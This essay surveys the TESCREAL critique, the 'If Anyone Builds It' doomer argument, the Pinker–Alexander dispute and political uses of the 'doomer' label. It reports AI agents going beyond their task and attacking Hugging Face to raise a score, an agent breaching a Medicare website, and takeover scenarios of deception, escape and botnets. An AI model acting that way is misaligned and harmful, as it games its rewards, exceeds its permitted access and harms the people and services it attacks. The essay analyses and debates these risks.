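Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the seven ideologies in the acronym, and treats the next three as variations on it. Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect a "singularity", a point when technology advances faster than people can follow, perhaps because AI systems keep improving themselves. Cosmists, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, want people to merge with machines, upload their minds to computers and eventually re-engineer space and time.

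The last three concern how to think and whom to help. Rationalists, whose community grew up around the LessWrong forum, try to reason with fewer mistakes. Effective altruists apply many of the same methods to doing good. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, because most people who will ever live may live then.

Torres says that each ideology grew out of earlier ones and that many of the same people shaped several of them. Yudkowsky, for example, came from the Extropians and founded LessWrong in 2009. Torres compares the result to suburban sprawl, in which towns grow together until they have no clear borders.

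The next claim links transhumanism to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", meaning that individuals, not the state, would choose the improvements. In its abstract, on the website of Gebru's research institute DAIR, *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It says the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.

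Torres then argues that doomers and accelerationists belong to one movement. Both expect advanced technology to bring a nearly unimaginable future of abundance, immortality and space travel, but doomers think AGI will probably destroy that future, while accelerationists think AGI will probably deliver it. In a separate article on effective accelerationists and effective altruists, Torres calls their visions of the future "more or less identical".

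The last step is what people might do for such a future. Bostrom has estimated that it could contain at least 10^58 digital people. If so, an action that cut the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would save 10^18 lives in expectation, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Anyone who followed this arithmetic to its conclusion could justify sacrificing almost anybody, and Torres fears that some people will do so.

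Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, also uses the acronym TESCREAL critically, to make sense of a debate that can otherwise look "entirely insane". Torres went further when Midlane (2025), in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, asked why they had started a podcast on the subject. Torres answered, "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!", then admitted that this was a bit grandiose.

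### How much of the thesis holds up?

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts much of it. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but Brennan finds that they share several assumptions: human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI will do much to shape it, and humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech, and would need a term like "liberal democracy" to understand their quarrels. "TESCREAL" can help a confused outsider in the same way.

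Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to be posthuman. Brennan argues that people can hold some of the views without the others, but does not argue that the views contradict one another. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* makes a similar complaint more heatedly, comparing this "lazy concept" to the stereotype that everybody from Aberdeen is mean with money.

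Torres's definitions give Brennan some support. Early in the Truthdig essay, a "TESCREAList" is someone who endorses most or all of the bundled ideologies, but later it is anyone "linked to more than one" of them. The second group is far larger. It could include someone who donates to malaria charities and reads LessWrong, so we can't infer much about its beliefs from those of the first group.

The historical links are the best-supported part of the thesis, and transhumanists confirm some of them. In the collection he edited, More names LessWrong as a place where his fellow transhumanists' concern with avoiding bias is especially evident. Torres is also right that some doomers and accelerationists hope for similar things, as Bensinger's statement shows.

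"More or less identical" is still too strong. Many people fear AI because they want their children to grow up, and have no opinion about colonising space. Even people who want a posthuman future can disagree about its most important features. Verdon says he is at peace with machines developing independently of people. Bostrom imagines somebody painlessly killing the whole population and replacing it with six billion very similar people, and says this would be wrong because "Human beings are not disposable". Whatever future each hopes for, Yudkowsky wants governments to forbid what Andreessen says it would be murder to delay, so a legislator who treated them as one movement could not tell how either wanted her to vote.

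The claim about eugenics is harder to judge. More says the modern movement had coined "transhumanism" for itself years before it learned that Huxley had used the word, which weakens the link to eugenics through the name. Bostrom's 2003 essay cites the eugenics movement as a warning against central planning of human improvement and treats individual choice as the safeguard. But choice is not a complete safeguard, because if most parents in a prejudiced society selected against the same traits, the result could resemble what a prejudiced government would have ordered.

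Torres also cites evidence about individuals. In an old email to the Extropian mailing list, Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, though Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Torres quotes a passage in which Bostrom lists less intellectually gifted people having more children as a possible existential risk. This is good reason to examine what Bostrom and his colleagues think about race and intelligence, but it is not evidence about the views of every engineer working on AGI, and it has no bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous.

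Torres claims that little of what is happening in AI makes sense without the bundle. The ideas probably help explain how the race began. For example, Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations that study existential risk, invested early in DeepMind, when AGI seemed very unlikely. The ideas explain less about why the race continues. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, and Brennan points out that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

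Brennan replies that few people act on the frightening arithmetic. Those who work on AI risk mostly think the danger is large and near, so they don't need to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous population. Philosophers tend to regard such calculations as paradoxes to escape. Many effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become monstrous. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled account of where to stop.

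Torres's best example is about nuclear war. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan responds that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres, who also supports a moratorium on AI research, has not explained how to enforce one without the threat of force. The point about enforcement is fair, but governments do not usually justify risking nuclear war by the chance of reaching the stars. On this example, Torres seems right that the imagined future is part of the justification.

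### Critics who reject the goal

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky want the same future but disagree about whether people will get it. Other critics do not want that future, and they think even a perfectly safe superintelligence could be a disaster if people used it to stop being human.

Some objections are religious. In 2004 the Vatican's International Theological Commission called it "unthinkable" to use genetic modification to produce a superhuman with new spiritual faculties, on the grounds that people do not make the human soul. A small 2005 study by the sociologist William Bainbridge found that people with strong religious views tended to reject transhumanist ideas and to see them as competing with their own.

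Religion does not always lead to that conclusion. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* endorses the Declaration because its aims converge with Mormon teachings about eternal progress and theosis, the idea that humans can become like God. Max More thinks this may be why he finds more Mormons than other Christians in the movement.

Torres uses the comparison with religion as a criticism and describes transhumanism as a faith that some atheists invented to replace the one they had lost, with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) in place of resurrection and AGI in place of God. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that the hopes are false, since medicine also offers some of what people once prayed for.

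Bostrom himself draws a more troubling parallel between becoming posthuman and entering heaven. Some Christians believe that souls must first lose many of their earthly attributes, and a sceptic may doubt that the purified soul is still the same person. The same doubt might apply to somebody who became posthuman. Bostrom answers that people can gain a lot of memory, intelligence and health without ceasing to exist, much as they remain the same people after an education. This is convincing for modest changes. For extreme ones, he falls back on the point that people can care about things other than their own survival, which is true but offers little to anyone who hopes to live for ever.

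Humanist critics worry more about what people owe one another. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 2004 that equal rights rest on the belief that all humans share an essence, and that enhancement could destroy this belief. Bostrom's requirement of wide access partly addresses this concern because it would keep enhancement from going only to the rich, but people who declined it would still live among others who were far more capable.

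More recent critics write with AI in mind. The poet and critic Adam Kirsch, in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), pairs transhumanists with radical environmentalists who would welcome human extinction, because both look forward to a world without us. The science writer Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), argues that humanity's greatest problems are social and that more intelligence is unlikely to solve them. The transhumanist astronomer Ćirković, in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a hostile review of both books, accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while demanding regulation to prevent it. But a person can consistently believe that companies will fail to build superintelligence and will do a lot of damage trying.

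Ćirković replies to Kirsch that new forms of life need not eliminate old ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He concludes that fears of AI exterminating people are "unsupported nonsense", a direct disagreement with Yudkowsky, though both are transhumanists. His examples show that replacement is not inevitable, but not that it is unlikely, since many species have died out after a more capable competitor arrived.

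He also asks what Kirsch's humanism would require in practice, and whether it would mean banning advanced AI research. Gebru and Torres start from different premises but offer one possible answer. They urge researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols. A humanist could then welcome an AI system that reads X-rays and oppose one designed to do everything. But companies increasingly use one general model for many tasks, so a government would have to decide how general a system can be before it counts as an attempt at AGI.

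## What do the people called doomers argue?

Yudkowsky also wants companies to give up on AGI. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, explained why in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. Many other people called doomers accept much of the argument but think catastrophe is far less likely, and some of them work for companies trying to build AGI.

### If anyone builds it

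The argument has four main premises:

1. Superintelligence is feasible, and companies will build it unless somebody stops them.
2. Today's training methods do not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend, so a superintelligence trained this way would almost certainly pursue something else.
3. A superintelligence that pursued something else would come into conflict with people, and it would win.
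4. Developers would get no second attempt, because the first failure would leave nobody able to correct it.

If all four are true, anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will kill everybody.

The third premise does not require the machine to hate people or to be conscious. A system with almost any ambitious goal can achieve more of it with more energy and materials, and little of it if someone switches the system off. People use the same energy and materials and can switch the system off, so it would have a practical reason to get them out of the way.

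The case for the first premise has become much stronger since the book came out. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for years, points out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), sums up the change since 2024 as a move from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anyone who doubted in 2025 that machines could outdo the best specialists at something so hard has much less reason to doubt it now, though a system that is superhuman at mathematics may still be worse than people at running a company.

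The second premise starts from how developers make these systems. They adjust billions of numbers in a model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Researchers can now interpret some parts of a language model, but they are far from being able to read off its goals. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, overstated this a little by saying that nobody can point to a particular part of a model and say what it does, as they can with ordinary code. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because it was rich in energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

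*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, describes two ways training can go wrong. In "specification gaming", a system does what its instructions literally require but not what its developers meant. In a "treacherous turn", a system appears to share its developers' aims during training and reveals different ones after it has become more capable.

In a test in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) did something close to specification gaming. They went beyond the limits of their task and together attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *AI会杀死我们吗，为什么最懂的人现在最害怕？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes an independent investigation which found that they did it to get a high score. This is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, even in one of the leading companies.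 It is weaker evidence for a treacherous turn, because the agents were pursuing the score that the test rewarded, not a hidden aim of their own.

Evidence for the third premise is mostly indirect, since nobody has fought a superintelligence. Yudkowsky often uses the example of chess, where a beginner playing against a strong program can't predict its moves but can predict who will win. Readers of the magazine The Argument, commenting on a piece about the book, disagreed about how much such comparisons show. One pointed to rats, pigeons and poison ivy, which thrive although people are far more intelligent. Another replied that other factors often decide the outcome when the gap in intelligence is small, but not when it is large. Rats are a poor test because few people have ever needed to get rid of every rat, and many other species died out when people wanted their land or meat.

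Recent warnings concern something much smaller than the defeat of humanity. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within six to twelve months a group of agents might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (商隐社, 2026) reports that he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Still, if he is right, AI systems may soon be able to run on machines their developers can't switch off, which would remove one of the main obstacles to the kind of disaster the book describes.

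The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Developers can reply that they are already making many attempts. When the 700 agents misbehaved, investigators found out, and OpenAI could correct its methods. Yudkowsky and Soares think such lessons may not carry over, because a system too weak to escape has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Whether they are right depends largely on how suddenly capabilities grow. If the first dangerous system closely resembles the one before it, developers can learn most of what they need in advance, though they would still have to use that knowledge. Grey and Segerie reproduce an assessment from the summer of 2025 in which none of seven AI companies scored above a D for its planning against existential risks.

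### From near-certainty to one in ten

A person can accept most of this and still expect humanity to survive. Someone who fully accepts the first, third and fourth premises, but thinks training would go right nine times out of ten, would put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. Opponents use "doomer" for this position as well as for Yudkowsky's.

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
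| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near-certain | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | Catastrophe, if someone builds superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | 46%; 20% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI; most humans die within the same ten years |
| Scott Alexander | Between 20% and 33% | Extinction, with no date |
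| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Extinction within a decade |

The top two estimates apply only if somebody builds superintelligence. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger, but was confident that governments would ban superintelligence in time, could put the overall chance of extinction quite low. The lower figures in the table are not necessarily reassuring. Hubinger's, for example, covers only ten years, and he gave it as a minimum.

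Some well-known warnings give no probability. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). "Might" could mean 2 percent or 60 percent. Jaan Tallinn has said that everyone under 60 is personally at risk, which is just as hard to turn into a number. If an estimate of one in ten is enough to make someone a doomer, more than half of the AI researchers in a 2024 survey cited in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) are doomers too.

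### Stop, or slow down?

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, with inspectors monitoring any collection of computer chips more powerful than about eight of the best ones sold in 2024. They want a halt because of the fourth premise. If tests on weaker systems can't show how a superintelligence will behave, a company still won't know after testing for twice as long.

Amodei's September essay asked companies to raise the capabilities of their best models more slowly, so that safety research could catch up. According to 商隐社, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, common safety standards for the industry, and coordination between countries. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, his competitors at OpenAI and xAI, publicly agreed with him. All three run companies that are trying to build very powerful AI, so calling them doomers in the same sense as Yudkowsky hides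 their disagreement with him about whether to build it.

Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls "plan A". He opposes campaigners who put all or most of their effort into "SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). These campaigners tell employees who think their company is endangering everyone to resign and warn the public. Alexander wants to keep a fallback, "plan C", in case no pause is agreed. In that plan, as Buterin describes it, the more careful companies build dangerous systems before anyone else and use their lead to make those systems safe.

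Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He also thinks he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears. Buterin objects that plan C is much the same as an openly nationalist race, in which "the good guys" also have to get there first. The plans would differ if a careful company spent its lead on safety. But during the race, outsiders would have trouble telling which plan the company was following, and even a well-meaning company could easily find reasons to put off the safety work.

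### What Pinker and Alexander dispute about the evidence

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist whose book Danaher used as his model of techno-optimism, has criticised doomers in print since 2018. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake and an audience vote. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He also called most of the doomers' scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paper-clip maker, and listed his arguments. Alexander answered them in his open letter of 6 October. Pinker responded on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

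Their first disagreement is about intelligence. Pinker says doomers treat it as a power that increases from animals to people to machines and ends in omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander replies that his argument needs only the common-sense claims that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. Psychologists have found a general factor of mental ability in humans, other primates and rats, meaning that individuals good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Alexander sees the same pattern in AI, where models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has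 a good argument for where it will.

He also reviews Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 the two men joined an online argument about why GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple problems, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems, and Pinker did not. In 2023 Pinker wrote of the AI of the day, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". On this record Alexander has been the better forecaster. But Pinker's point about experiments still matters for the third premise, because a superintelligence designing a new weapon might have to test it, which would take time and could give people a chance to notice.

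Pinker has also argued, in *Enlightenment Now*, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what people meant by their instructions. Both claims could be true and still offer little reassurance. The agents at OpenAI showed that a system can break the rules to get a better score without wanting power. And the second premise of the argument concerns what a system pursues, not what it understands. The inventors of sweeteners knew why sugar tastes good, but they still made substitutes that lack its calories.

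In his November essay Pinker turns to probabilities. According to an abridged Chinese translation, 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), he lists six things that would all have to happen for AI to kill everyone:

- somebody builds a superhuman AI that can invent unheard-of weapons;
- it adopts the goal, or the subgoal, of killing every human being;
- it hides this from its engineers and escapes their control;
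- it gets the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on islands and in submarines;
- it overcomes governments, armies, health services and other AI systems;
- it carries out the whole plan without a fatal mistake.

For the overall chance to be 30 percent, each of the six steps would need a probability of about 82 percent, because 0.82 to the sixth power is about 0.30. An overall chance of 10 percent would need about 68 percent per step, and the 90 percent or higher that Pinker attributes to MIRI's leaders would need more than 98 percent per step.

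The calculation is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain, since few people could defend 98 percent six times in a row. It is less damaging to Alexander, because each number has to be the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. An AI that had invented new weapons and deceived its own engineers would probably be good at evading health officials too, so 82 percent may not be too high for the later steps. The second step is also stricter than it needs to be. Pinker himself cites a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which the machines' factories produce so much waste heat that the oceans boil, which would kill everyone even if no system had that as its goal.

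Pinker's joke about dates works less well. He opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in April 2025, and remarks that its most likely year is only six weeks away. But *AI 2027* gives 2027 as the most likely year for AI to become extremely capable, not for everyone to die. In the passage Pinker quotes, the AI releases its biological weapons in mid-2030.

Some of the other arguments appear in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice that awards points to each man. Pinker dismisses estimates such as Alexander's as "moods with decimal points". He has some reason to, since Alexander has given both one in five and one in three. But either figure would justify a great deal of caution, so the difference may not matter much to a government.

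Pinker also thinks AI's dependence on chips and electricity produced by people is a safeguard. Alexander expects people to hand over control of that production voluntarily. This is one of the more useful disagreements in the exchange because anyone can watch what happens. If companies put AI in charge of power stations and chip factories, Pinker's safeguard will weaken, whatever the AI's goals are. The two men also disagree about whether AI systems could suffer, but that has little bearing on whether the systems are dangerous.

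According to its subtitle, the essay explains "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Pinker supports work on safety and accepts that AI could do serious harm. The editors of the Chinese version say he fears that talk of doom causes panic and fatalism and distracts from cyberattacks, biological threats and agents that escape control. According to Robbins, Pinker wants companies to be liable for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power.

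The distinction helps sort policies, since someone can support liability without expecting extinction. It is harder to apply to evidence. When 700 agents attack a website to improve their score, Pinker can call it a safety problem for engineers to fix, while Yudkowsky can call it an early and fairly harmless case of what will one day kill everyone. They would be describing the same fault but disagreeing about what will happen if engineers haven't fixed it by the time AI is far more capable.

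### Kaplan's criticism

Jerry Kaplan, who in 1979 earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, is blunter than Pinker. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an interview with Claire Lehmann (2026), he called the public debate "a real clown show". He said people fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that humans are exploiting them and decide to wipe humanity out, which he called "complete and absolute nonsense".

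Perhaps many people do fear that, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on anything coming alive or resenting anyone. Kaplan is more persuasive on what to do now. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says agents are "another matter", presumably because they can act as well as talk. He wants people to concentrate on near and obvious risks, such as weak cybersecurity and the question of who should pay when an AI product does damage.

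Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, takes a similar view of a case in which an OpenAI agent breached a website of Medicare, the American health insurance programme. He thinks the danger was mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. Liability laws would give companies a strong reason to prevent accidents like this, but would do less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for, which is the kind that worries doomers most. Still, the two concerns overlap more than Kaplan's tone suggests, because both sides would welcome an agent that reliably stays within its limits.

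### What they dispute about conduct

Much of the anger in these exchanges is about perceived insults rather than how dangerous AI is. Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He accuses Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people worry about AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker denies having insulted him, apologises for any offence, and says that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

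Pinker has sometimes mixed criticism of arguments with criticism of the people who make them. In remarks published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said that people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit was building long chains of reasoning from one dubious assumption after another. He may be right about the chains, but he was also criticizing a group of people. Alexander admitted that he had not proposed the debate to seek the truth and that he would have enjoyed watching Pinker "squirm", which lends some support to Pinker's decision not to take part.

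Other critics suspect that AI company executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to win rules that would shut out competitors. Alexander replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the executives were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. The second point is strong evidence that the executives are sincere, but sincerity does not excuse their later conduct. 商隐社 accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of removing their own safeguards and speeding up while talking about safety, which people could do even if they believed their own warnings.

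People also disagree about whether the warnings do any good. Marcus agrees that AI is already causing harm, but thinks the constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, draws the opposite lesson from the same month's news: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." Researchers could test whether hearing that AI may kill them makes people more likely to support new laws or more likely to give up. Even a clear answer would not settle what somebody who believes the warning ought to say, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in four can hardly be expected to keep quiet because the news is discouraging.

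## Who applies the labels, and with what effect?

In 2025 and 2026, American officials and chief executives began using "doomer" in public, mostly while arguing against new rules for AI. Some gave reasons for thinking the doomers were wrong, but more often they offered explanations for why doomers talk as they do.

### Sacks and Huang on "doomers"

David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the podcast All-In, became President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, or "AI czar". In August 2025 he wrote on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, set out Sacks's four reasons. First, doomers had expected one model to improve itself and outperform all its rivals, but five American companies kept overtaking one another. Second, open-source models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost. Third, start-ups were building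 specialised products on top of the general models. Fourth, the models still needed people to prompt them, check their work and choose their goals.

The first of these reasons counts against anyone who expected a single AI to pull far ahead, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies to whichever company builds a superintelligence, however close its rivals are. The last reason has held up less well. Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives, and eleven months later OpenAI's agents went beyond their task and attacked Hugging Face.

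By October 2025 Sacks was questioning Anthropic's motives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Regulatory capture means that companies get the rules written to suit themselves, for instance by making them too expensive for small competitors to follow. In the same post, Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). These charges could be true whether or not Clark was right about AI.

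Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) described him as the former czar. A month later, Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks had portrayed alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his co-hosts also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the election season.

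Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the company whose chips most AI companies depend on, is less consistent in his remarks. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* quotes him complaining on a podcast that "very well-respected people" had done damage with a "doomer narrative", but also saying it would be "too simplistic" to call everything the doomers say irrelevant. In March 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, he said he had been surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated into Washington D.C." He distinguished between warning people out of real concern and using rhetoric to scare them, and suggested that people who scare others sound smarter, raise money more easily and sometimes achieve regulatory capture.

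Huang's account of their motives kept changing. In May he granted that people warning of an AI apocalypse were trying to be helpful, though he thought their predictions would backfire (Ma, 2026). In July he told Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" and that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage" (Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). In September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry had new products to sell, and that the best way to get customers was "to create a problem" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026).

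Huang also has a financial interest. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development that month, share prices slipped because a slower build-out would mean fewer chip sales. If a financial motive discredited a view about AI, it would discredit Huang's reassurance as much as the warnings.

### Hostile names from the worried side

People who fear AI also label their opponents. Futrelle's September 2026 article addressed "AI risk deniers", a phrase modelled on "climate denier". It likens people who doubt that AI will kill everyone to people who reject a well-established scientific finding, although AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction.

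"Transhumanist" can also be an accusation. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, gave his *War Room* programme a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, whose 2023 book *Dark Aeon* is subtitled *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Another label is "successionist", for someone who would accept or welcome AI replacing humanity. In a 2025 essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argued that such views spread partly because they relieve the distress of thinking about the danger. That may be true, but like Huang's remark that doomers like to sound clever, it explains why people hold a view without showing whether the view is right.

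In illuminem's *AI, dystopia, and the dangerous comfort of optimism*, a historian describes members of an online community dismissing her and a friend as "overly dystopic". She objects that they ignored experts' warnings. She also points out that many members were designers, entrepreneurs and businesspeople, whose "professional incentives" favour stories of progress, and calls their optimism "wishful thinking". Her complaint about the label is fair, but she then dismisses the people who used it in a similar way.

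These names probably do less damage than "doomer" has done, because the people who use them have less power. Sacks was advising a president when he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and a company criticized by the government has more to lose than a stranger criticized in an online argument.

### Journalists and their two sides

Journalists use the names because they have to tell readers in a few words where somebody stands. Axios called Huang an "anti-doom evangelist" in a headline, and Basu wrote there that Trump had been "an AI accelerationist from the start". Levy used "doomer godfather" for Bostrom in WIRED.

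A journalist who picks the two ends of a debate also decides who looks moderate. Lichtenberg described a war of words between Huang and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who objects to being called a doomer. He then put Sacks near the middle, close to Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve, because Sacks had called the current situation "Goldilocks". This made Sacks look like a centrist, even though he had just said that the doomers were wrong and that predictions of mass job losses were overhyped.

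Serious publications have used harsher words. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A week after the editorial, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research".

### Trump's words in autumn 2026

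On Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump responded in a series of social media posts to the executives who wanted slower development. He wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes the post in which he called himself that. The same day he phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a summit run by Sacks's podcast, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

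As Basu points out, Trump had already used "hoax" for climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. His supporters could therefore tell that he wanted them to dismiss the new warnings about AI, without learning anything about the technology.

Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as criticism of the executives' business sense, but it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that Anthropic is using regulation to beat its competitors, because rules that would bankrupt the company can't also give it that advantage. If Trump is right about what the rules would cost, the executives' support for them is some evidence that they mean what they say.

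Trump soon changed his tone. On 29 September he announced that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described the accord as involving internal and external reviews. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) linked the name to Trump's effort to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". His use of the term for the whole technology makes the vocabulary harder to follow, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "superintelligence" for something far beyond present AI.

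In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November, Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails." He was open to working with Democrats on them, provided the guardrails did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that nobody knew how strong a safeguard he would accept.

Eleven days later he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", which people must manage carefully. Reports differ on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust"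 in place of "globalist". The difference matters because a president could reject international rules and still sign a strong American law. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) supports "globalist", but "anything to control and stifle SI" would seem to cover a strong American law too.

In ten weeks, Trump went from denying the danger to saying that somebody has to manage it. His policy changed less, from no new controls to voluntary ones and a task force. He may have listened to the executives he met in September. He also had an electoral reason. CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026) reported that Republicans had just lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven in the Senate. A binding law would be better evidence than another speech that he has changed his mind.

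### How a label replaces an answer

Suppose an engineer says that nobody can reliably control the systems her company is building. A critic could dispute her evidence. He could also call her a doomer, implying that she is gloomy by temperament, or a fear-monger, implying that she has an ulterior motive. Either label explains her warning without reference to the systems, and people who accept that explanation may not look for another. In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis mocked the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be so silly, which he named "Bulverism."

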